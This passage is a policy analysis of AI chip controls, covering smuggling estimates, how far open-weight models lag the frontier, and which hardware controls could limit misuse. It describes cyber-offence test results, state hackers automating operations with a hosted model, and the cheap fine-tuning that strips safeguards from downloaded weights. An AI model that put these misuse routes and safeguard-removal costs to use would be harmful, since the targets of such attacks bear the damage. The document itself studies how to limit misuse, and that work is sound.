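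They estimated the chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. They assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. They then used a weighted combination of the two methods to reach the final estimate of 660,000.

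Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Epoch AI, CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from the CNAS study and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure.

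Trade statistics are a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents, though the other methods may have already counted some of these chips.

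Investigators can document far fewer chips individually. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS says these numbers almost certainly understate the true volume.

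With estimates this uncertain, it would be hard to tell whether a new control was working. A tracking rule could stop 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, a considerable achievement, without producing a change that anyone could distinguish from estimation error.

### How many months behind?

Capability measures compare finished models rather than chips. The usual measure is the lag between the best model reaching some level of performance and another group's model reaching it. Most studies compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

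Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day it studies, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag between that date and the day studied averaged four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

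The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in just 5% of statistical resamples. If it had to score higher than the older model, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind, but the margins of error overlap so much that it might have been level with Gemini.

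Governments run their own tests, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Both have tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with closed models whose release dates are known, but doesn't give a lag in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and an older figure for models that run on consumer hardware.

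| Model or group | Skills | Lag behind the best models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | Overall | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI, January–May 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI, April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | Release dates in CAISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | Release dates in CAISI, July 2026 |
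| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | Overall | A year or less | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

The named models in the table are all Chinese, so the lag from closed to open-weight models is currently almost the same as the lag from the United States to China. China's closed models do not seem to be ahead of its open-weight ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through Alibaba's service, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6. The two lags would differ more if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, or if an American company published the weights of a model close to its best.

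Much of the disagreement over the size of the lag comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks more easily than on tests they have never seen. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

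The measured lag also depends on the difficulty of the task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer exercises that simulate an attack on a network. These two results give the range of four to seven months. The institute's earlier internal tests of open-weight models had found a lag of six to ten months, so the cyber lag appears to have shortened.

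All these lags leave out models that companies have built but not released publicly. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. CAISI measured scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A lag behind publicly available models is the right measure for someone choosing which service to buy, but unreleased models matter more for estimating what a thief could gain by stealing weights.

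A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. After a jump like that, a model only a few months behind can be much weaker. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's new model significantly below the most recent frontier models.

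News reports often give a percentage gap instead, which is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily had put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

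A percentage gap can shrink because a test has become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 96% for GPT-5.5, so neither model has much room to improve. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. The trend could also reverse. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported at the end of November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It listed export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models among the pressures on Chinese developers.

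The lag before frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware is the least certain of these figures and one of the most important for the choice of scope, because neither option would normally cover home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at a year or less. Epoch's more recent scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on its release in February 2026. That beat the 142.0 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models a year earlier, but fell short of the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 reached in April 2025. So the lag was at least ten months, and about a year still looks reasonable. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model would take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on an expensive gaming card, though compression usually reduces performance somewhat.

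### Who could train or run a model?

Access measures are meant to count actors directly. For training, the usual method is to choose a compute threshold and estimate how many developers have crossed it or could do so.

Counting the developers that have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP is getting harder, because leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both from 2025, but its table has no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An up-to-date count would therefore involve a good deal of guessing. The picture is simpler at the national level. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in it.

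A fixed training-compute threshold also becomes a worse indicator of capability as training methods improve. The original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 148. A regulator who counted only developers above 10²⁵ FLOP would include GPT-4's developer but could miss Moonshot, whose model is much stronger.

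The number of actors who could cross the threshold is easier to estimate, at least roughly. An H100 running at a realistic 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then need

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 290,000 chip-days. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could finish in 90 days. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's mixed group would be enough for about 1,000 such clusters, and the median estimate of smuggled chips for about 200. These are upper limits, since many of the chips are in smaller groups or busy with other work, and a developer also needs data and skilled staff. Even so, compute alone would not keep the number of possible developers very low.

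Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 700 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold it in its more than 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes would make no visible difference to any national total, but if they were of this class, they would fill seven such servers.

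Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nearly anyone with access to a server can run the model and, as CAISI points out, remove its safeguards. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, so at least some of the capability is cheap to use as well as easy to obtain.

Actors who don't own chips can rent them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, which leaves about 16 million. It then makes further deductions, including the compute set aside for leading American AI developers. Other customers already rent many of the remaining 9 million, so fewer are free on any given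 day.

Ownership data count a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia or Texas as the cloud company's. Epoch AI notes that US export rules generally allow such rentals, subject to sanctions checks and restrictions on use. A newer Epoch AI dataset, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), partly fills this gap by estimating how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. It provides much more information about the most powerful developers than about the thousands of smaller customers, who might include a malicious one.

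Nobody can reliably count the actors who copy a model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, often by sending it a very large number of questions through an ordinary customer account. This may shorten the capability lag, but benchmark scores do not show how much of the improvement came from copying. Theft is even harder to measure. A group that stole the weights of an unreleased model would have no lag, but if it kept quiet, the published lag would still be about four months.

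### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. As chips and training methods improve, each dollar buys more effective computation. More actors can then afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and every actor can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect).

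Suppose that reaching some capability costs $900 million today, and that the cost falls by a factor of three each year. In two years, any developer with $100 million to spend will be able to reach it. But a company that still spends $900 million will then get what $8.1 billion would buy today. If more computation keeps producing better models, that company will have moved on to capabilities that the newcomers can't yet afford.

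More generally, let *e* be the amount of effective computation that a dollar buys, and *C* the amount a capability requires. As *e* rises, the minimum budget for the capability (*C*/*e*) falls, and the effective computation available to a developer with budget *B* (*B* × *e*) grows. A policy that slows the rise in *e* would therefore weaken both effects.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. That gives governments some time to prepare, for instance by building defences, before many others have the same capabilities. Controls on chips could lengthen this period by making computation scarcer or more expensive for the followers, but open release, theft and distillation can shorten it greatly.

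A steady lag is not evidence that controls have contained a capability. Kimi K2.6 scored higher in April 2026 than GPT-5 had in August 2025. If open-weight models stayed four months behind, the leaders would keep their advantage, but everyone else would get each new capability four months later. The lag matters most when two sides compete, such as when defenders use a better model to find flaws before attackers do. For a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, the number of actors at that level matters more.

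### Succeeding on chips and failing on capability

If location checks on exported chips had stopped all smuggling into China before the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China would have had 1.12 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.78 million, a 37% reduction. This would have been a great success by any hardware measure, and it would have required controls only on chips bound for high-risk buyers.

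Even if all the smuggling had been stopped, Chinese developers could probably still have trained a model like GLM-5.2. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days would use about 0.3% of the remaining 1.12 million. The shortage might have delayed them, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, but there is no good estimate of how long. Once the weights were public, a criminal group in a third country could still have downloaded them and run them on a single rented server, as it can now, so only the date it got the model would have changed.

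Someone who judges controls by the number of diverted chips would therefore tend to prefer the targeted option, which achieves most of the result while covering far fewer chips. That option would do little to reduce the number of actors able to run a dangerous model, since a criminal's server is unlikely to be on any list of high-risk sites, so someone who counts those actors would tend to prefer comprehensive coverage. But comprehensive coverage may not limit that number for long. If models on gaming cards continue to match frontier models about a year later, even a rule that worked on every data-centre chip would have only about a year before the capability reached hardware it did not cover.

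## What do malicious users need, and which controls touch it?

Most people who want to misuse AI need few chips, and many need none, because they can use a company's model through an ordinary account. Hardware controls most constrain those who need thousands of chips, mainly states and large companies.

### Four kinds of attacker

A lone individual has little money and no staff, so AI is useful mainly as a substitute for skilled helpers. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026. In under two months, the attacker broke into hundreds of internal servers and copied hundreds of millions of citizen records.

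Criminal groups can afford to rent servers and will usually pick the cheapest tool that works. Terrorist organisations may have no more money, but some want mass casualties, and sanctions don't deter them, so discussions of terrorism and AI concentrate on biological weapons. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan calls biological weapons a particularly concerning form of misuse because AI could give non-experts step-by-step help with work that once required specialists.

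States have their own hackers, laboratories and data centres. Even so, according to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, to automate 80% to 90% of an operation in 2025. They could presumably have obtained chips, but with a hosted model they didn't need any. States still have more to gain from owning chips than other attackers do, because they could train specialised systems to search a chosen target's software for unknown flaws whenever they needed one.

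### How many chips each route takes

The figures below are orders of magnitude. They assume H100-class chips running at 40% of peak speed, and 90 days for any training run.

| Route | AI chips needed | Who could do it | Hardware control that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a hosted model | None | Anyone with an account | None directly |
| Run a small open-weight model | One gaming card | Almost anyone | None, if consumer chips are exempt |
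| Run a leading open-weight or stolen model | Tens | Anyone who can rent or buy a few servers | Licences, approved-model lists, controlled deployment |
| Fine-tune away a model's safeguards | Tens, for days | Anyone with the weights and some skill | The same |
| Train a specialised biological model | Tens to hundreds | Skilled groups, companies, states | Blocks on certain data |
| Train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,000 | Companies, states | Cluster limits, compute receipts, training blocks |
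| Train a frontier model | 100,000 or more | A few companies and states | The same |

A hosted model runs in a lawful data centre, on chips doing the work their owner bought them for. The provider is the one who can intervene, by monitoring requests, refusing some and banning users.

When attackers run a model themselves, memory sets the minimum number of chips they need. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte each, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes and would need three servers of eight H200s, or two servers at half a byte each. This is several times the hardware that a 700-billion-weight model needs, but a small company could rent it. A stolen model of the same size would need the same hardware, but the thief would first have to break into a developer's systems, which is beyond most individuals.

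Fine-tuning needs somewhat more memory than running a model. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on one ten-thousandth as much data as it was trained on would take roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about two days. Attackers may not even need to fine-tune. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which safeguards had little effect, with DeepSeek V4 Pro refusing tasks only occasionally.

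Training a competitor to the best models takes far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a 90-day run of that size would occupy about 160,000 H100s. No known terrorist or criminal group has access to anywhere near that much compute.

Chips also affect how well a finished model performs, because models get further in long tasks with more computation. IAPS reports that raising the limit on simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved results by up to 59%. But at the prices UK AISI quotes, a 100-million-token run cost only about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If chip controls made computing ten times as expensive, the GLM-5.2 run would still cost less than $500. Scarce chips would therefore do more to limit how many targets a criminal can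 attack at once than to prevent any one attack.

### What the cyber tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave a few large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their software first. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

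UK AISI's independent study, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

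In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation six times out of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had managed.

Open-weight models followed within months. In July, Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The gap was larger in a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

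Moonshot then trained Kimi K3 further and published the new weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with the version of Mythos that Anthropic released in June, and the two performed about equally on three new simulations with stronger security measures. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) gives the details. On the easiest network, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. Kimi refused nothing, needed no modification, and cost about $42 per successful attack.

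About seven months passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the publication of weights for a roughly comparable model. In the spring, IAPS had forecast that Chinese developers would reach that level by November or sooner. The US government tightened the restriction in June by ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, but the order could not affect a model that Moonshot had trained itself.

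Moonshot tried to make the public version less dangerous by removing security-related material from two stages of training. Maier reports that on the company's own test of attacking recently disclosed flaws, a version trained without this precaution solved 90.5% of the tasks. The published version failed twice as often but still solved 81.0%. Moonshot says it never set out to teach the model hacking, and that much of the ability came from security material mixed into its general training data.

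Closed models have since improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in early December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed "Zero Energy", UK AISI's hardest simulation, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete.

Success in a simulation doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated networks have no human defenders and the model starts with a foothold inside. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in exploiting flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Reports from actual attacks are also more mundane than the tests. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025, most of which used familiar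 methods faster and more cheaply. Those figures predate Mythos Preview, so they are weak evidence of what criminals will do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Biology and the compute threshold

The public evidence on biological misuse is much thinner, partly because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. OpenAI based this judgement on tests of knowledge and planning. A novice would still have to get the materials and do the laboratory work, and a good written answer from a model doesn't prove that they could do either.

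The concern extends beyond general-purpose chatbots to the specialised models biologists use, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Chan's essay for Brookings identifies tools for designing proteins and viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, as especially high-risk. These models are hard to cover with compute thresholds because they can be useful at a small fraction of the size of a frontier chatbot.

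Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each letter, so the total was about

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is less than a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Evo 2 is a research tool, and its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. A group that included them would also have been under the threshold.

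One remedy is a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2. But about 32 H100s can reach it in 90 days, and training a small language model with 7 billion weights can also exceed it. A chip that only counted operations could not distinguish that language model from a biological one, and if it blocked everything above 10²³ FLOP, it would stop a lot of harmless university research.

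The chip would have to recognise the data as well. Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG's guarantee processor might detect some particularly risky types of biological data with fairly simple software. Nobody has shown this working against people who disguise the data. The check would also have to cover small jobs, or an attacker could still run a finished biological model.

Biological misuse may be easier to control outside the data centre. In the Brookings essays, Michael O'Hanlon points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make other kinds of arms control more practical. He suggests screening people who seek advanced equipment for making DNA. This would cover attackers whichever AI model they used, even if they used none.

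### Why a chip cannot recognise malice

Aarne and Petrie argue that malice usually lies in how someone uses a result, not in the computation that produced it. They use the example of a search for software flaws. If a bank's security team and a criminal both ask the same model to look for flaws in the same banking software, the model reads the same code and gives both the same list, which the bank uses to repair the flaws and the criminal uses to exploit them.

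However sophisticated the chip, any rule it applies must allow or block a job based on what the chip can detect, such as the instructions, the data and the size of the job. If two jobs look identical, the rule must treat them identically. A better classifier can't help, because the information that distinguishes the bank from the criminal is not available to the chip.

A trusted outside organisation might tell the chip which users have permission to test which systems. Aarne and Petrie think this is conceivable, but warn that it would in effect give the organisation discretionary power over what people could run.

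Some cases are less evenly balanced between harmless and harmful uses than the search for flaws. Instructions for spreading a dangerous pathogen have few innocent uses, and a long series of requests may reveal a purpose that no single request does. Hosted providers already look for such patterns. Petrie and colleagues accept that chips could enforce a distinction wherever acceptable and unacceptable computations differ, and they hope research will find more of these differences. There may be few for cyberattacks, because much of a defender's work is doing what an attacker would do.

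When the content of a request doesn't settle whether to allow it, a developer can still choose which users get access, or block that use for everyone. Anthropic chose the users for Project Glasswing. In December it said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, Martin reports. Such a block stops criminals, but it also stops researchers who want to find weak encryption before criminals do.

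Aarne and Petrie list five restrictions that the argument does not rule out, because applying them doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. Three are region locks, operating licences and blocks on large training runs. The other two would limit a chip to approved computations, such as particular models with their safeguards on, or prevent it from processing certain kinds of data, such as some biological data.

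Region locks and training blocks do not stop a criminal who rents a server in a permitted country and runs a published model. A licensing authority can refuse to renew a criminal's licence, but it must first find out that the criminal has the chips.

A list of approved computations would be the most effective control against open-weight models. A chip that ran only approved models would not run Kimi K3.1 Pro, or an altered copy of any other model, for any user. But it would no longer be a general-purpose computer, so researchers who train their own models and companies that modify open ones would need permission for ordinary work. Such a list might suit chips that a company sells to a distrusted buyer for one purpose, but it would be a drastic rule for every data centre.

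Controlled deployment avoids much of that burden by restricting the weights instead of the chip's other work. Petrie and colleagues expect compute controls to govern only the most compute-intensive AI, since motivated attackers will always find some unregulated chips, but they see controlled deployment as the exception. If a frontier model's weights never leave approved devices in readable form, attackers have nothing comparable to run on those chips. This protection lasts only until a developer publishes the weights of a similar model, as Moonshot did.

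### Using the delay to adapt

If restrictions on a capability eventually fail, their value lies in the delay they provide. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 piece by the policy researcher Helen Toner, argues that governments should plan on this basis. Toner agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists or criminals do catastrophic harm and that society isn't ready for it, but rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

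The argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The frontier will keep needing enormous clusters, while the access effect gradually puts any fixed capability within almost anyone's reach. Misuse by terrorists is a problem of fixed capabilities.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The system would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the real nuclear regime was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.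 Chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but hardly one for running a published model.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power companies and hospitals improve their security, build better tools with the newest models, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability sooner or delaying its spread. Toner therefore supports limited efforts to slow proliferation, including keeping new frontier models private for a time.

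*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) took a similar position earlier. It argues that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it impedes good uses as well as bad ones. It presents adaptation as a complement to such controls. According to Lawfare, the five English-speaking countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance now also believe they can no longer keep powerful offensive cyber tools in benign hands.

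Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber skills, while Ansari's faster estimate for broad coverage with new on-chip mechanisms was about five and a half years. Such mechanisms therefore can't lengthen the buffer for anything today's models can do, but they could matter for capabilities that appear in the 2030s, if those still need large clusters. Toner doubts that firmware controls could stop terrorists and thinks export controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but considers both more promising for policies aimed at the frontier.

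Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short for adaptation, because new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Something close to this happened with Kimi. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models in July, but Moonshot brought Kimi level with Mythos 5 after only about three months of further training on the same base. Moonshot used far more computation for this stage than it had for Kimi K3, so a criminal group probably couldn't have done the same, but another well-equipped company might have.

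### Do defenders with more compute stay ahead?

Some people reply to Toner that governments should protect defenders' lead at the frontier and needn't worry so much about what happens to last year's models. They argue that if defenders always have better models and more chips than attackers, they can find each flaw first, or design a vaccine against anything an older model could help to create. Toner thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of adaptation.

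The lead is real. OpenAI's newest models completed the simulation that the best open-weight model could not, and Glasswing's members had months to search their software for flaws before anyone could download a comparable tool. Defenders also have an advantage over attackers, because a flaw they fix everywhere can't be exploited again.

Finding a flaw takes computing, but repairing it everywhere is difficult because thousands of organisations have to install an update, and some must shut down equipment to do so. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment in which only 15% installed updates monthly or more often. Most sectors did so quarterly or less often. If open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, an operator that updates quarterly gets one or two rounds of repairs in that time.

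Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. According to figures in the IAPS analysis, the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. An organisation that updates every 90 days will wait 45 days on average to install a given repair. Better frontier models would find more flaws and so lead to more repairs, which could leave such an organisation with more known but unrepaired flaws at any one time.

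Also, the defenders with the most compute are often not the ones in danger. Glasswing's known members were mostly large technology companies. IAPS found no sign that they included major makers of industrial control equipment. It also notes that the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software can rarely pay to run such models. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing's members and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

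In biology the advantage is weaker still. A better model may help design a vaccine faster, but factories have to make it and clinics have to administer it while the infection spreads. More AI chips would do little to speed up those steps.

The reply works best for rivalry between states. A hostile state's hackers can use large amounts of computing power to search for unknown flaws in a well-defended target, and a defender with more computing power has a better chance of finding those flaws first. IAPS recommends keeping export controls partly for this reason. The number of chips on each side doesn't matter in this way when a criminal uses a rented server to attack a hospital that hasn't installed its updates.

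## What can controls on high-risk facilities prevent?

Targeted controls can be most useful against resale by chip owners who have a business to protect, and against theft of model weights that nobody has copied yet. They are much less useful against a small group that buys ordinary chips elsewhere. How well they work depends on the kind of site they cover and whether the chips only report information or also restrict use.

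### Untrusted recipients

Suppose a company abroad buys AI chips that report their location. It can still sell them on, but it may get caught. Resale is worth the risk only if

*G* > *q* × *L*,

where *G* is what the company gains from the sale, *q* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is what it would then lose, for example through a ban on buying more chips.

At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, reselling 2,000 chips would bring in at most $36 million. Epoch AI's central assumption was that investigators had detected about 25% of diverted chips. If that is also the chance of catching a given company, any company with more than $144 million to lose already has good reason not to resell. If location checks raised the chance to 90%, that threshold would fall to $40 million. The checks would therefore mainly deter medium-sized companies. Even certain detection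 would not deter a shell company, which has almost nothing to lose.

The people most likely to misuse chips are hard to deter for similar reasons. A terrorist organisation is usually under sanctions already and has no lawful chip orders to lose. A government that wants chips for a secret military project may accept further sanctions. The penalty also tends to fall on whoever signed for the chips, who may be several sales away from the person using them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect location checks to limit misuse only indirectly, by discouraging lawful buyers from reselling. If a determined group does get chips, only better vetting of the original buyer could have stopped it, and the chips themselves can't help with vetting.

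The Supermicro case shows what location checks might add to ordinary inspections. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. It also alleges that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors, and that two men used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them before a government inspection.

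A dummy server can look real, but it has no private key, so it can't answer a ping. The checks would still have come too late for some of the chips. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, which at the same prices is about 28,000 H100-equivalents. But the alleged scheme ran for many months, so if servers had failed a check early on, most of the later orders could have been stopped.

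Enforcement works differently because it reduces *G*. Few people would pay $18,000 for a chip that will stop working within a month, so expiring licences could make resale unattractive even to a shell company. Aarne and Petrie add that a government can use such a mechanism to enforce its own export controls without persuading rival governments to trust it. CNAS suggested starting with firmware licences on chips bound for countries where diversion is most likely.

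However, the licence has to survive an attack by the chip's owner. CNAS distinguishes owners who want to keep their tampering secret from those who don't care who knows. Seals that reveal tampering may be enough for an owner who expects inspections, but they are useless on a stolen chip that no inspector will see. That chip needs protection that keeps the attacker out, and Ansari rates licences enforced in hardware as still needing research and development.

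### Frontier training sites

Verification at a frontier site could let a developer prove that it has not trained a model above some limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the developer's compute receipts would have to account for all the work the site's chips could have done in a given period. If they do, and none of the jobs belongs to a forbidden training run, then no such run took place there in that period. Observers could also check that every model the developer has published matches a reported run.

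A company could still train a secret model elsewhere and keep it for its own use. Aarne and Petrie think this becomes less likely as training gets more expensive, since few companies would spend so much on a model they couldn't release. This argument has become weaker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for frontier developers, predicts that as AI research becomes automated, the best models will be worth more to their developers as researchers than as products. Anthropic has already finished a model, Mythos Preview, and not released it to the public.

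Adding enforcement would not stop a developer from breaking the rules on other chips. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 0.3% of the more than 50 million H100-equivalents that probably exist by now. No company is known to sell chips with a built-in limit on training. The developer would still need a site with well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide.

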